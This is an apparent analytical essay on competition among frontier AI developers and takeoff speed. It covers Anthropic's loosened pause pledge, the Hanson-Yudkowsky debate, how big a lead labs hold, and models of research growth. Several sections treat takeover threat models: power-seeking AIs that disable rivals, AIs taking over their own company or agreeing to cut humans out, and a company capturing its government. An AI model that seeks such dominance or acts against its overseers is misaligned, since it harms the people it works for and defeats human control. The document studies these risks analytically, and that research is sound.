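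Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements can't show how much of the change competition caused, because a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that also suits its investors. Still, the decision is what the models predict, and the reason Anthropic gave matches their explanation.

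Anthropic has argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe. In the 2013 model, a pause by the leader leaves the risk unchanged if there are at least three teams and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second team takes the lead, and its expected gap to the team behind it is the same as the old leader's was. For a lone pause to do harm, the companies that take over have to be less careful than the one that paused, which Anthropic plainly believes about its rivals.

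Other models are more favorable to Anthropic's old pledge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab gets anyway, and speed up if it is small. Either way, one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to every lab. Anthropic had a reasonable case that its pledge would do little by itself, but a weaker case that it would do harm.

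### The race to the top

Anthropic has always claimed that competition can also make companies more careful. Its chief executive repeated the argument in November, describing a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a company publishes a good safety method, others can adopt it. If responsible practices also attract the best staff, rivals have to match those practices or lose people.

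In Amodei's example, many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When one accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei has a large stake in the theory, but the mechanism is believable, because researchers who can train frontier models are scarce and a company that loses several of them over one issue will notice.

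Safety frameworks are the best evidence that competitors can make each other more careful. Anthropic published its first one in 2023, and by the middle of 2026 five of the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute had them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. That would be a lasting gain, because a company can change its own policy but not a law. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, which it must follow even if a rival is careless.

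A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having them in the autumn of 2026, and a White House accord with leading AI companies then advocated similar steps across the industry, by Amodei's account. It is too early to say whether the evaluators will change any company's decisions.

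These practices are visible and fairly easy to adopt, and they don't make a company fall behind in the race. A pause does, and the race to the top has not produced one. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits a tension in the strategy, which is that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. A recruit may well prefer the company with the better safety team, but probably few would insist on joining the one that will finish second.

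This may be why companies that won't slow down alone ask for laws that would slow everyone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests needn't be purely public-spirited, because limits on all firms relieve the pressure on each to trade safety for speed. Amodei's essay makes such a request, proposing legislation to slow frontier development and to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, the kind of practices that the race to the top is meant to spread by example.

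## Could one project get far ahead of all the others?

A close race would end if one project pulled so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. The leader would then have time for every precaution it wanted, but everyone else would depend on its competence and goodwill. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog about whether a small AI project could get that far ahead. People still debate the question in much the same terms.

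### The debate of 2008

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff build better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. What, Hanson asked, would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working? Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later published the exchange as a book. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.)

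The nearest thing to a real UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve each other, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was years ahead of almost everyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference even if Engelbart had traveled to the future and seen modern software. Most tools need a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If AI is like that, a project that cuts itself off from the community will fall behind.

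Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when resources are unequal, when early wins make later wins easier, and when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need each other's inputs. Adding competitors brings the best closer to the second best but takes it further from the average. Hanson's historical examples showed a reassuring trend. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

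Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. An AI that redesigns its own thinking becomes a better designer, whereas a computer mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing. In a post titled *hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out or explode, because steady growth at a pace humans find comfortable would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One commenter objected that people would do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and that even a very capable AI would rely on the human economy for its parts, so it would be tied to human speeds at least at first.

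Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay inside one project because different AIs can't easily share what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". In 2008, nobody building a chess program could buy ready-made understanding and plug it in. It was easier to have the program learn everything again from examples. Sharing code improvements would be just as hard when every project had its own design. AIs sophisticated enough to get around this would already be able to do AI research, and by then, he thought, the takeoff should have started somewhere.

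Hanson replied that every new technology starts out with incompatible designs. People tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail before they settled on what worked. Once a standard design emerges, competitors can share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He thought AGI researchers had incompatible designs because they cared more about writing papers than about making real systems.

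Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than people often assume. Hanson guessed that after the next great transition the whole economy might double in somewhere between a week and a month, which would still be fast. Yudkowsky thought that a foom would probably take much less than two years, but that his argument would still hold if it took that long. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping something secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

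So they mainly disagreed about whether the growth would happen in one place. Hanson estimated that the world's total capacity was, very roughly, ten billion times one person's, so an AI that began weaker than a person would have to grow by more than that factor to overpower everyone else.

### What has happened since

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described modern AI very well. The frontier models are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of raw data. Yudkowsky said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, and expected progress to come mostly from deep insights into how intelligence works. Hanson liked Cyc, a project that filled a computer with common-sense facts, and called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

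Hanson's predictions about sharing have held up better, though. The frontier projects have converged on much the same way of building their models. Hanson also said that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which is a fair description of training on the internet. Progress has also needed huge investments in data centres, so the idea of a small team getting far ahead in secret, with a handful of programmers teaching its AI, looks much less plausible than it did in 2008.

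Yudkowsky was right to doubt that we would get many narrow AIs, each with human-level judgement in one trade. He argued that doing even one job as well as a person requires most of a mind's abilities, and compared such a narrow AI to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Today one model can write software, discuss a contract and prove theorems. He was also mostly right that projects would find it easier to share data and repeat the learning, since each company still trains its own models.

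None of this settles Yudkowsky's claim about recursion, which was about what happens when AI does the research. The evidence since 2008 comes from a period in which people did most of it. Convergence makes it easier for rivals to use an advance once they learn of it, but the company that made the advance can still keep it secret.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Current leads are short. Dario Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

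Amodei knows what Anthropic has in private, but he presumably knows much less about his rivals' unreleased models. He was also explaining why Anthropic's six-week delay was "very substantial", and six weeks looks like a bigger sacrifice when leads are short. Still, his figures are consistent with the stream of competing releases. In a comment on the post, RogerDearnaley suggested that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If that is right, the 6-to-12-month figure may soon be out of date.

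The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the same figures are also a rough estimate of how far freely downloadable models lag behind the frontier. As long as developers keep releasing such models, even a project without good ideas of its own needn't be much more than a year behind. This limits how far a leader's public models can get ahead of the field, but not how much more computing power the leader can have.

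A company that copies a rival's ideas can still fall behind if it has less computing power. Suppose three companies start level, hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of their combined computing power, and progress in proportion to their shares. The second-largest would need 20 months to achieve what the largest does in 12, so after a year the leader would be eight months ahead. In practice, more computing power probably brings less than proportional progress, and advances spread between companies, so the gap would be smaller. The shares are also hard to estimate from outside, because companies only partly disclose their computing power and rent much of it from each other or from the same suppliers.

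### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Bostrom's test compares the lead with the length of the takeoff. Using Amodei's figures, and taking nine months as the middle of his range for China, the positions at the moment the leader finishes would be:

| Length of takeoff | American rival, 3 months behind | Chinese rival, 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Starts in 2 months | Starts in 8 months |
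| 6 months | Halfway through | Starts in 3 months |
| 2 years | 21 months in | 15 months in |

A six-month takeoff is hard to classify, because several American companies might go through it together before China had begun. The United States would then be far ahead of China, even though no single American company was far ahead of the others.

The table assumes that leads stay the same length during the takeoff, which they might not. Also, if progress is accelerating, most of the gain in capability comes near the end, so a rival halfway through the takeoff in time could be far less than half as capable as the leader.

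### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, whose view became the main alternative to Yudkowsky's, expects competition to make takeoff gradual. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms it nearly as much, because a worse version is easier to build. With many developers looking for anything useful, few large gains will be left for one of them to make all at once. By the time the most powerful systems arrive, the leader will be competing with rivals and governments that have had strong AI for a while.

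AI Impacts gives Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A doubling in four years would still be far faster than any in economic history, but there is good precedent for growth speeding up this gradually. According to AI Impacts, the only times when world output seems to have doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long were before 3000 BC, and output estimates for the Stone Age are not very reliable.

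Yudkowsky offers the human brain as a counterexample. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build cities. He called this only a "light suggestion" that intelligence suddenly becomes much more powerful beyond some threshold. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so large gains were still available, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can.

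 That works well when many companies are chasing the same improvement, and poorly when one of them finds something the others weren't looking for.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that one project would still have at least a 30% chance of being able to dominate the rest.

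He drew his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a lead of 30 years was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times as fast.

Nobody got 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its inventions in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. However, inventions leak more from an economy than from a company, and Kokotajlo saw no reason for leaks to speed up as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. A leading AI company could live on its investors' money, "go quiet", and use everyone else's published research while hiding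 its own.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival can gain those ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader now needs 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

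He illustrated this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. That is what happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

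The correction removes most of the argument's force where research is widely shared. Kokotajlo told a commenter that the argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". He still thought that if one corporation was doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to get far ahead.

### What a three-month lead is worth

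If capability grows by a factor of $g$ each year and the leader is $L$ years ahead, the leader is $g^L$ times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, the leader is about 1.8 times as capable ($10^{0.25}$) if annual growth is tenfold, and about 5.6 times as capable ($1000^{0.25}$) if it is thousandfold.

| Lead | Capability grows tenfold a year | Capability grows a thousandfold a year |
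|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Kokotajlo's two cars correspond to moving right along a row of the table. The lead is still three months, but it now represents three times as much progress. The wind also shortens the lead, which moves you up the table. If the lead shrinks from three months to one as growth rises from tenfold to a thousandfold, the leader is still 1.8 times as capable as its rival. So faster progress helps the leader only if its lead in months shrinks by a smaller factor than progress speeds up.

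Against four equal rivals, a leader with 1.8 times the capability of each has 31% of the group's total, and one with 5.6 times has 58%. Even the smaller share exceeds Kokotajlo's 30% threshold for dominance, which suggests that either his threshold is too low or an ordinary lead is more dangerous than it looks. I would guess the threshold is too low, because having capability in a data centre doesn't yet give a project power over anybody.

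 Several more things have to go right for the leader:

- It has to act quickly. A follower three months behind will reach the leader's present level in three months, so the leader must turn its advantage into something lasting before then, or keep growing faster.
- The advantage has to be of the right kind. Yudkowsky pointed out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred. An AI that is 5.6 times as fast, or that thinks thoughts its rival can't, may be worth far more than 5.6 times as many copies.
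- It needs physical means. Weapons, factories and chips take time to build, and other people own most of them. Rival states also have nuclear weapons, which a better AI doesn't automatically disarm.
- Its own government has to let it. Christiano thought that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but not a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company needn't fight its government if it can capture it through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company's own AIs had already taken over the company.
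- Its rivals have to fail to stop it. Hanson compared the situation to a dozen people standing round a ring of unlimited power. Anyone who reaches for it may be killed by the others first.

Rivals could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to one very large project.

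### Attack, defence and lag

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the leader's problem as a contest among autonomous, power-seeking AIs. The first AI to become capable enough has a reason to disable the others before they can interfere with its plans, and the others have a reason to prepare a defence.

Call the time needed to attack $A$, the time needed to defend $D$, and the second AI's lag behind the first $L$. Each AI also needs a takeoff time $T$ before it can do either. The leader wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

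$$T + A < L + T + D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A < L + D$$

Takeoff time cancels out because it delays both sides equally. If the defender lags the attacker by 90 days, an attack that takes 60 days succeeds even against an instant defence. An attack that takes 120 days fails if the defence takes less than 30.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who compared the length of takeoff with the lag between projects. But he asked whether the follower would have started its takeoff by the time the leader finished, while the model is about whether the follower can protect itself in time. Takeoff length also cancels out only if both takeoffs last equally long. If the leader needs six months and a follower that copies its methods needs only four, a three-month lag shrinks to one month. A longer takeoff leaves more time for such copying, so its length probably does matter.

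Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate how much the chance of a unipolar outcome depends on the assumed lag, attack time and defence time. Someone who expects the lag to be months, and attack and defence to take days, might put the chance at 92% or more. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3%. Nobody knows the real attack and defence times. Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because each side finds only a few weaknesses and they rarely find the same ones. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all the weaknesses.

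An AI that could win might still not attack. In a fuller version of the model, it weighs what it would gain by winning against what would happen if the attack failed, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. If it would lose nothing by failing, it attacks whenever it has any chance of winning. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more inclined to defend, because an unseen leader could destroy it while it prepares to attack.

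Additional AIs also favour defence, because an attacker has to beat all of them, divide its resources among them, and face more possible attackers itself. A larger field tends to shorten the lag between each AI and the next. In this model, fragmentation therefore makes domination by one AI less likely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity is better off if many AIs survive than if one wins. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI wins, people have a 10% chance of a good future. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence through alliances, as small states do. The main danger is a long war among the AIs in which people are civilian casualties.

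The argument depends on the other nine-tenths being unable or unwilling to get rid of people. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs with no love for humans would easily agree to cut humans out, since humans would be slow, defenceless and of no use. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to wreck those institutions by robbing one group. This hesitation protects people only while the AIs can't separate human rights from their own, and human societies have often denied rights to one group while keeping them for the rest. Having many AIs also adds little safety if similar training gives them all the same flaws.

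### How advances spread

Ideas still spread between projects through publications and job changes, as Bostrom described in 2017, but rivals learn more from a released model. Even if its developer explains nothing, they can see that a capability is possible, so they know where to spend their own effort. If the weights are open, they also get the finished system.

Distillation lies between the two. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This avoids Yudkowsky's barrier between different designs, because the knowledge is passed on as ordinary text and the two models needn't be alike inside. Distillation copies what the stronger model does without revealing how it was built, so it is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

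On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

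Both governments have reasons to describe distillation as they do. If Washington is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by guarding access to their models. If distillation is only one factor, China's own researchers would keep the gap from growing much. Changes in the Chinese lag as American companies tighten access will be fairly good evidence of which government is right.

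Theft would be quicker than any of these. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the leader's current system the same day, but would still need the computing power to run it and the skill to improve it. Anthropic said better protection for its weights was one of the main reasons for its six-week delay.

### Secrecy

Most of these channels depend on a company releasing something. Outsiders can't distil or download a model that its developer uses only internally. Kokotajlo's scenario of leading companies becoming secretive therefore remains the most plausible way for a short lead to become a long one. This holds even after his correction, which concerned the effect of shared research, because secretive companies share less of it.

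Secrecy also makes leads hard to measure. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but the first finished its model six months earlier and the second only one month earlier. They look level, but the first company is five months ahead. If capability is growing tenfold a year, its best system is about 2.6 times as capable as its rival's. If the company has used its unreleased model for AI research during those months, the gap may be larger.

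Companies have reasons to release their models. They need revenue to pay for computing power, and a company that holds back its best models may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. These pressures weaken if a model becomes more valuable for doing research than as a product, or if a government funds the work. Safety restrictions can also protect a developer's lead, because rivals can't easily copy a model that only the developer and a few trusted partners may use.

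## Does dividing the field slow takeoff or speed it up?

A company that keeps its best model secret and uses it for research may pull ahead, but if its rivals do the same, it can't learn from them. Four such companies would waste a lot of effort discovering the same things, and one company with all their computers might get further. But four rivals probably attract more money than one company would, and none of them can easily stop to check its work. A simple model of research growth helps compare these effects.

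### Growth when AI does the research

Let $A$ be the level of a project's software, meaning how much research its AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, borrows an equation from the economics of innovation. Ignoring a constant that only sets the units, it is

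$$\text{growth rate of }A = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to parallel effort. If $\lambda = 1$, four times the effort makes research four times as fast. If $\lambda = 0.5$, it makes research only twice as fast, because researchers repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.3$, each doubling of $A$ lowers the growth rate by 19% for the same effort.

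Once AI does all the research, effort equals the software level times the computing power $C$, so

$$\text{growth rate of }A = A^{\lambda-\beta}C^{\lambda}$$

Better software makes AI researchers more productive, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries for them to make. Growth accelerates if the first effect, $\lambda$, is larger than the second, $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes less time. With $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, and the explosion isn't sustained. Economists summarise this with the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

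### Four projects in place of one

If $n$ equal projects divide the computing power and share nothing, each one grows at the rate

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and four projects, each progresses at half the speed of a single pooled project at the same software level. A takeoff that would take six months in the pooled project would take a year in each of the four. If rivalry quadruples the field's total resources, each project has as much computing power as the pooled project would have had, and there is no slowdown.

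The number of projects doesn't affect the exponent of $A$, so growth accelerates whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. In this model, dividing the field slows an explosion but doesn't affect whether one happens. The delay could still be valuable, since an extra six months is a long time for a government caught by surprise.

Real projects differ in size, and the date of the first takeoff depends on the largest. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a leader with half of all the computing power runs at 71% of the pooled speed, no matter how many small rivals share the other half.

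How much division slows each project also depends heavily on $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 1$, each of four equal projects runs at a quarter of the pooled speed, but if $\lambda = 0.1$, each runs at 87% of it. $\lambda$ may be low once AI researchers number in the millions. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models leave out a limit on how much research can usefully happen at the same time. Some experiments can't start until others finish, and a merged project with four times as many AI researchers would still have to wait for them. If so, neither merging nor splitting projects would change the speed of research much.

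### Leaks and repeated work

The calculation assumed that projects share nothing, but advances do spread. Let $k$ be the share of its rivals' advances that a project learns about and hadn't already made itself. If useful advances simply add up, each project's speed compared with a pooled one is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)k}{n^{\lambda}}$$

For four projects with $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives:

| New and useful share of rivals' advances | Same total resources | Twice the resources | Four times the resources |
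|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| One-third | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| All | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

So if projects learn a third of what their rivals discover, a divided field moves as fast as a pooled one. If they learn more than that, the divided field is faster, because in this example a single company with four times the resources gets only twice as far, as its teams get in each other's way. Four companies with different ideas avoid some of that crowding. But a well-run merged company could also avoid it by splitting into four independent departments that told each other everything, so the figures above 1 count against a badly organised merger as much as they support rivalry.

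Duplication lowers $k$ even when nothing is secret. Suppose four companies each run 1,000 experiments, 600 of which are the same at every company. Together they run 4,000 experiments, of which only 2,200 are different. If they publish everything, each company gets 400 new results from each rival, so $k$ is 40%, which is enough to make up for the division. If they publish only their successes, they will also repeat each other's failures.

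AI may make duplication worse, because projects that give similar agents similar problems will probably get similar answers. *Academia x Industry* (2026), which discusses chip research in an age of AI agents, warns that parallel efforts risk rediscovering the same innovations and reducing the return on research. It also expects groups optimising the same kind of program to use different strategies and prompts, at least in the near term, and recommends combining their solutions. Rivals can't easily do that while they keep their solutions secret.

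Leaks also lose value as research gets faster. If research is ten times as fast as before, an advance that takes three months to leak to a rival arrives after two and a half years of progress at the old pace. By then, the rival may have found it independently or no longer need it. Division therefore slows research more in the middle of a takeoff than before it.

Splitting the few best researchers among several companies, by contrast, could hold every company back early on, while people still do the hardest parts of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks AI can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the share that needs humans. Once that share is close to zero, a project can make as many copies of its best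 AI researcher as its computers can run, and it no longer matters much if a rival employs the best human researcher.

### Money, variety and impatience

Rivals spend money to keep up with each other. Investors who would be patient with a lone AI company may invest heavily in the second-best of four. This effect is separate from the one in the earlier race model, where having more firms puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed, but both bring AGI sooner.

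With no sharing at all, four projects need four times the resources to match a single pooled one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, a rate at which it quadruples in 14 months. Rivalry therefore makes up for the whole loss from not sharing if it has brought the chip build-up forward by 14 months. That seems a modest effect for a contest among several of the richest companies in the world, though nobody can observe how the field would have grown without the rivalry. In the short run, however, some of the extra money only bids up the price of the same chips.

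Money matters even more if computing power is what limits research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve only through experiments that use a lot of computing power, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. They find that the length of the tasks AI can complete then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving one rate halves the other. In such a model, splitting the field sets every project back once without changing how fast it grows afterwards, while a race that makes investment grow faster speeds up progress for as long as the race lasts.

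A divided field also has the advantage of trying different approaches. If an important advance requires a new method, and each line of research has a 20% chance of finding it this year, four independent lines have a 59% chance between them. A single large project could pursue all four, but its managers may prefer to commit all their resources to the one they believe in. Several participants in the AGI-09 survey opposed a single crash programme for this reason. Variety also makes sudden jumps more likely, because the developers who find the method may not share it.

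Rivalry can also lead developers to spend less time checking their systems. In an early paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that giving AIs more computing power would speed up progress but make it impossible for people to supervise them in detail. They expected that the powers most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

Skipping safety tests speeds up a developer more as a takeoff proceeds. Suppose each new generation of AI takes four months of research and two months of safety testing. A developer that skips the testing goes 1.5 times as fast. Once AI has cut the research to two weeks, skipping the same two months of testing makes a developer five times as fast. Waiting periods are meant to preserve this time for testing. The pressure to skip tests could therefore eventually speed up a divided field more than duplicated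 work slows it down, though a merged national project with a foreign rival would also face that pressure.

Together, these effects suggest that dividing the field among a few large companies slows early research slightly at most and may well speed it up. A larger slowdown would require secretive projects, a high return to parallel effort, and investors who would have spent just as much on one company.

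### Does racing early make takeoff gentler?

Some people think an early race would be safer than a late one, even if it brings AGI sooner. The argument derives from Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Several researchers had predicted human-level AI from the falling price of computing power alone, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if software turned out to be the harder part.

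Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and the explosion can grow only as fast as they get more chips. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep getting cheaper for years while researchers look for the missing insight. When they find it, they can immediately use the surplus computing power, called a "hardware overhang", to run many copies or a much faster AI. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months and the insight comes 15 years after one human-level AI would have been affordable, the developers can run about a thousand copies on the first day.

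Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would probably be slow at first, that a late one would probably be sharp, and that a late but smooth one was hard to argue for coherently. A supporter of racing could add that rivalry gets the software written before too many spare chips build up, and that it gives people practice with weaker systems. But Sandberg didn't recommend a race. He thought a sharp takeoff would encourage developers to compromise on safety, and his suggested precautions included limiting arms races and perhaps even slowing improvements in chips.

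Rivals buy chips as well as write software, which is a serious problem for the argument for racing. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, a race that reached AGI in three years would end with 36 times today's computing power. A calmer field that spent the same amount every year, and relied on chips getting twice as good every 18 months, would need nearly eight years to have as much. It could therefore reach AGI almost five years after the racers without a larger overhang.

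Sandberg also assumed that an AI would need about as much computing power to run as its developers could afford. Modern AI needs far more computing power to train than to run, so a large overhang is likely whenever AGI arrives. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its existing computers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current models. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate is for one company in a divided field, so dividing computing power among companies has not removed the overhang.

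Early racing probably spreads some progress out, since the public has had several years to get used to increasingly capable models. But it has also led to investment in the hardware that would make the last stage fast, so it seems more likely to bring the dangerous stage sooner than to make it less dangerous.

### Estimates of the return to research

Whether growth accelerates once AI does the research depends on $r$, which researchers have tried to estimate from historical data. Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure each improvement and record how many tests they run. These data gave an $r$ of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 remains plausible. In four other areas of software, the central estimates exceeded 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate.

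Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research.

| Area | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 |
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| AI research, allowing for limited computing power | Below 1 |

The last row also comes from Ho and Whitfill. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they found that allowing for a shortage of computing power cuts the effective return about threefold. The uncertainty is large even without this correction, with a 90% range of 0.38 to 2.7 for one of the three areas.

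Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up if nothing else slowed it. Averaging the three areas gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of $A$ takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

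That $\lambda$ is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the research effort more than doubles the speed, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a source of diminishing returns. One possible reason is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimate attributes to researchers some progress that chips made possible. With the same $r$ but $\lambda = 0.5$, the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months instead of 17. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 would also mean that four projects that share nothing each run at a seventh of the pooled speed. The assumptions behind the 17-month figure therefore imply that a merger would speed up takeoff a great deal.

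### The dispute over computing power

Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress that needs no additional hardware. According to its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the improvements come from better training methods, data and designs, which a company can use immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

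The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need computers. A million brilliant researchers with one computer between them would spend most of their time in a queue. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number, $\rho$. If $\rho$ is negative, there is a ceiling on how fast research can go with fixed computing power, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. Giving labour and computing power equal weight, the ceiling is

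$$\text{maximum speed} = 2^{-1/\rho}$$

times the speed before automation. The ceiling is also proportional to computing power, so four projects that share nothing would each have a quarter of it:

| $\rho$ | Ceiling for one pooled project | Ceiling for each of four projects |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 25 |
| 0 | None | None |

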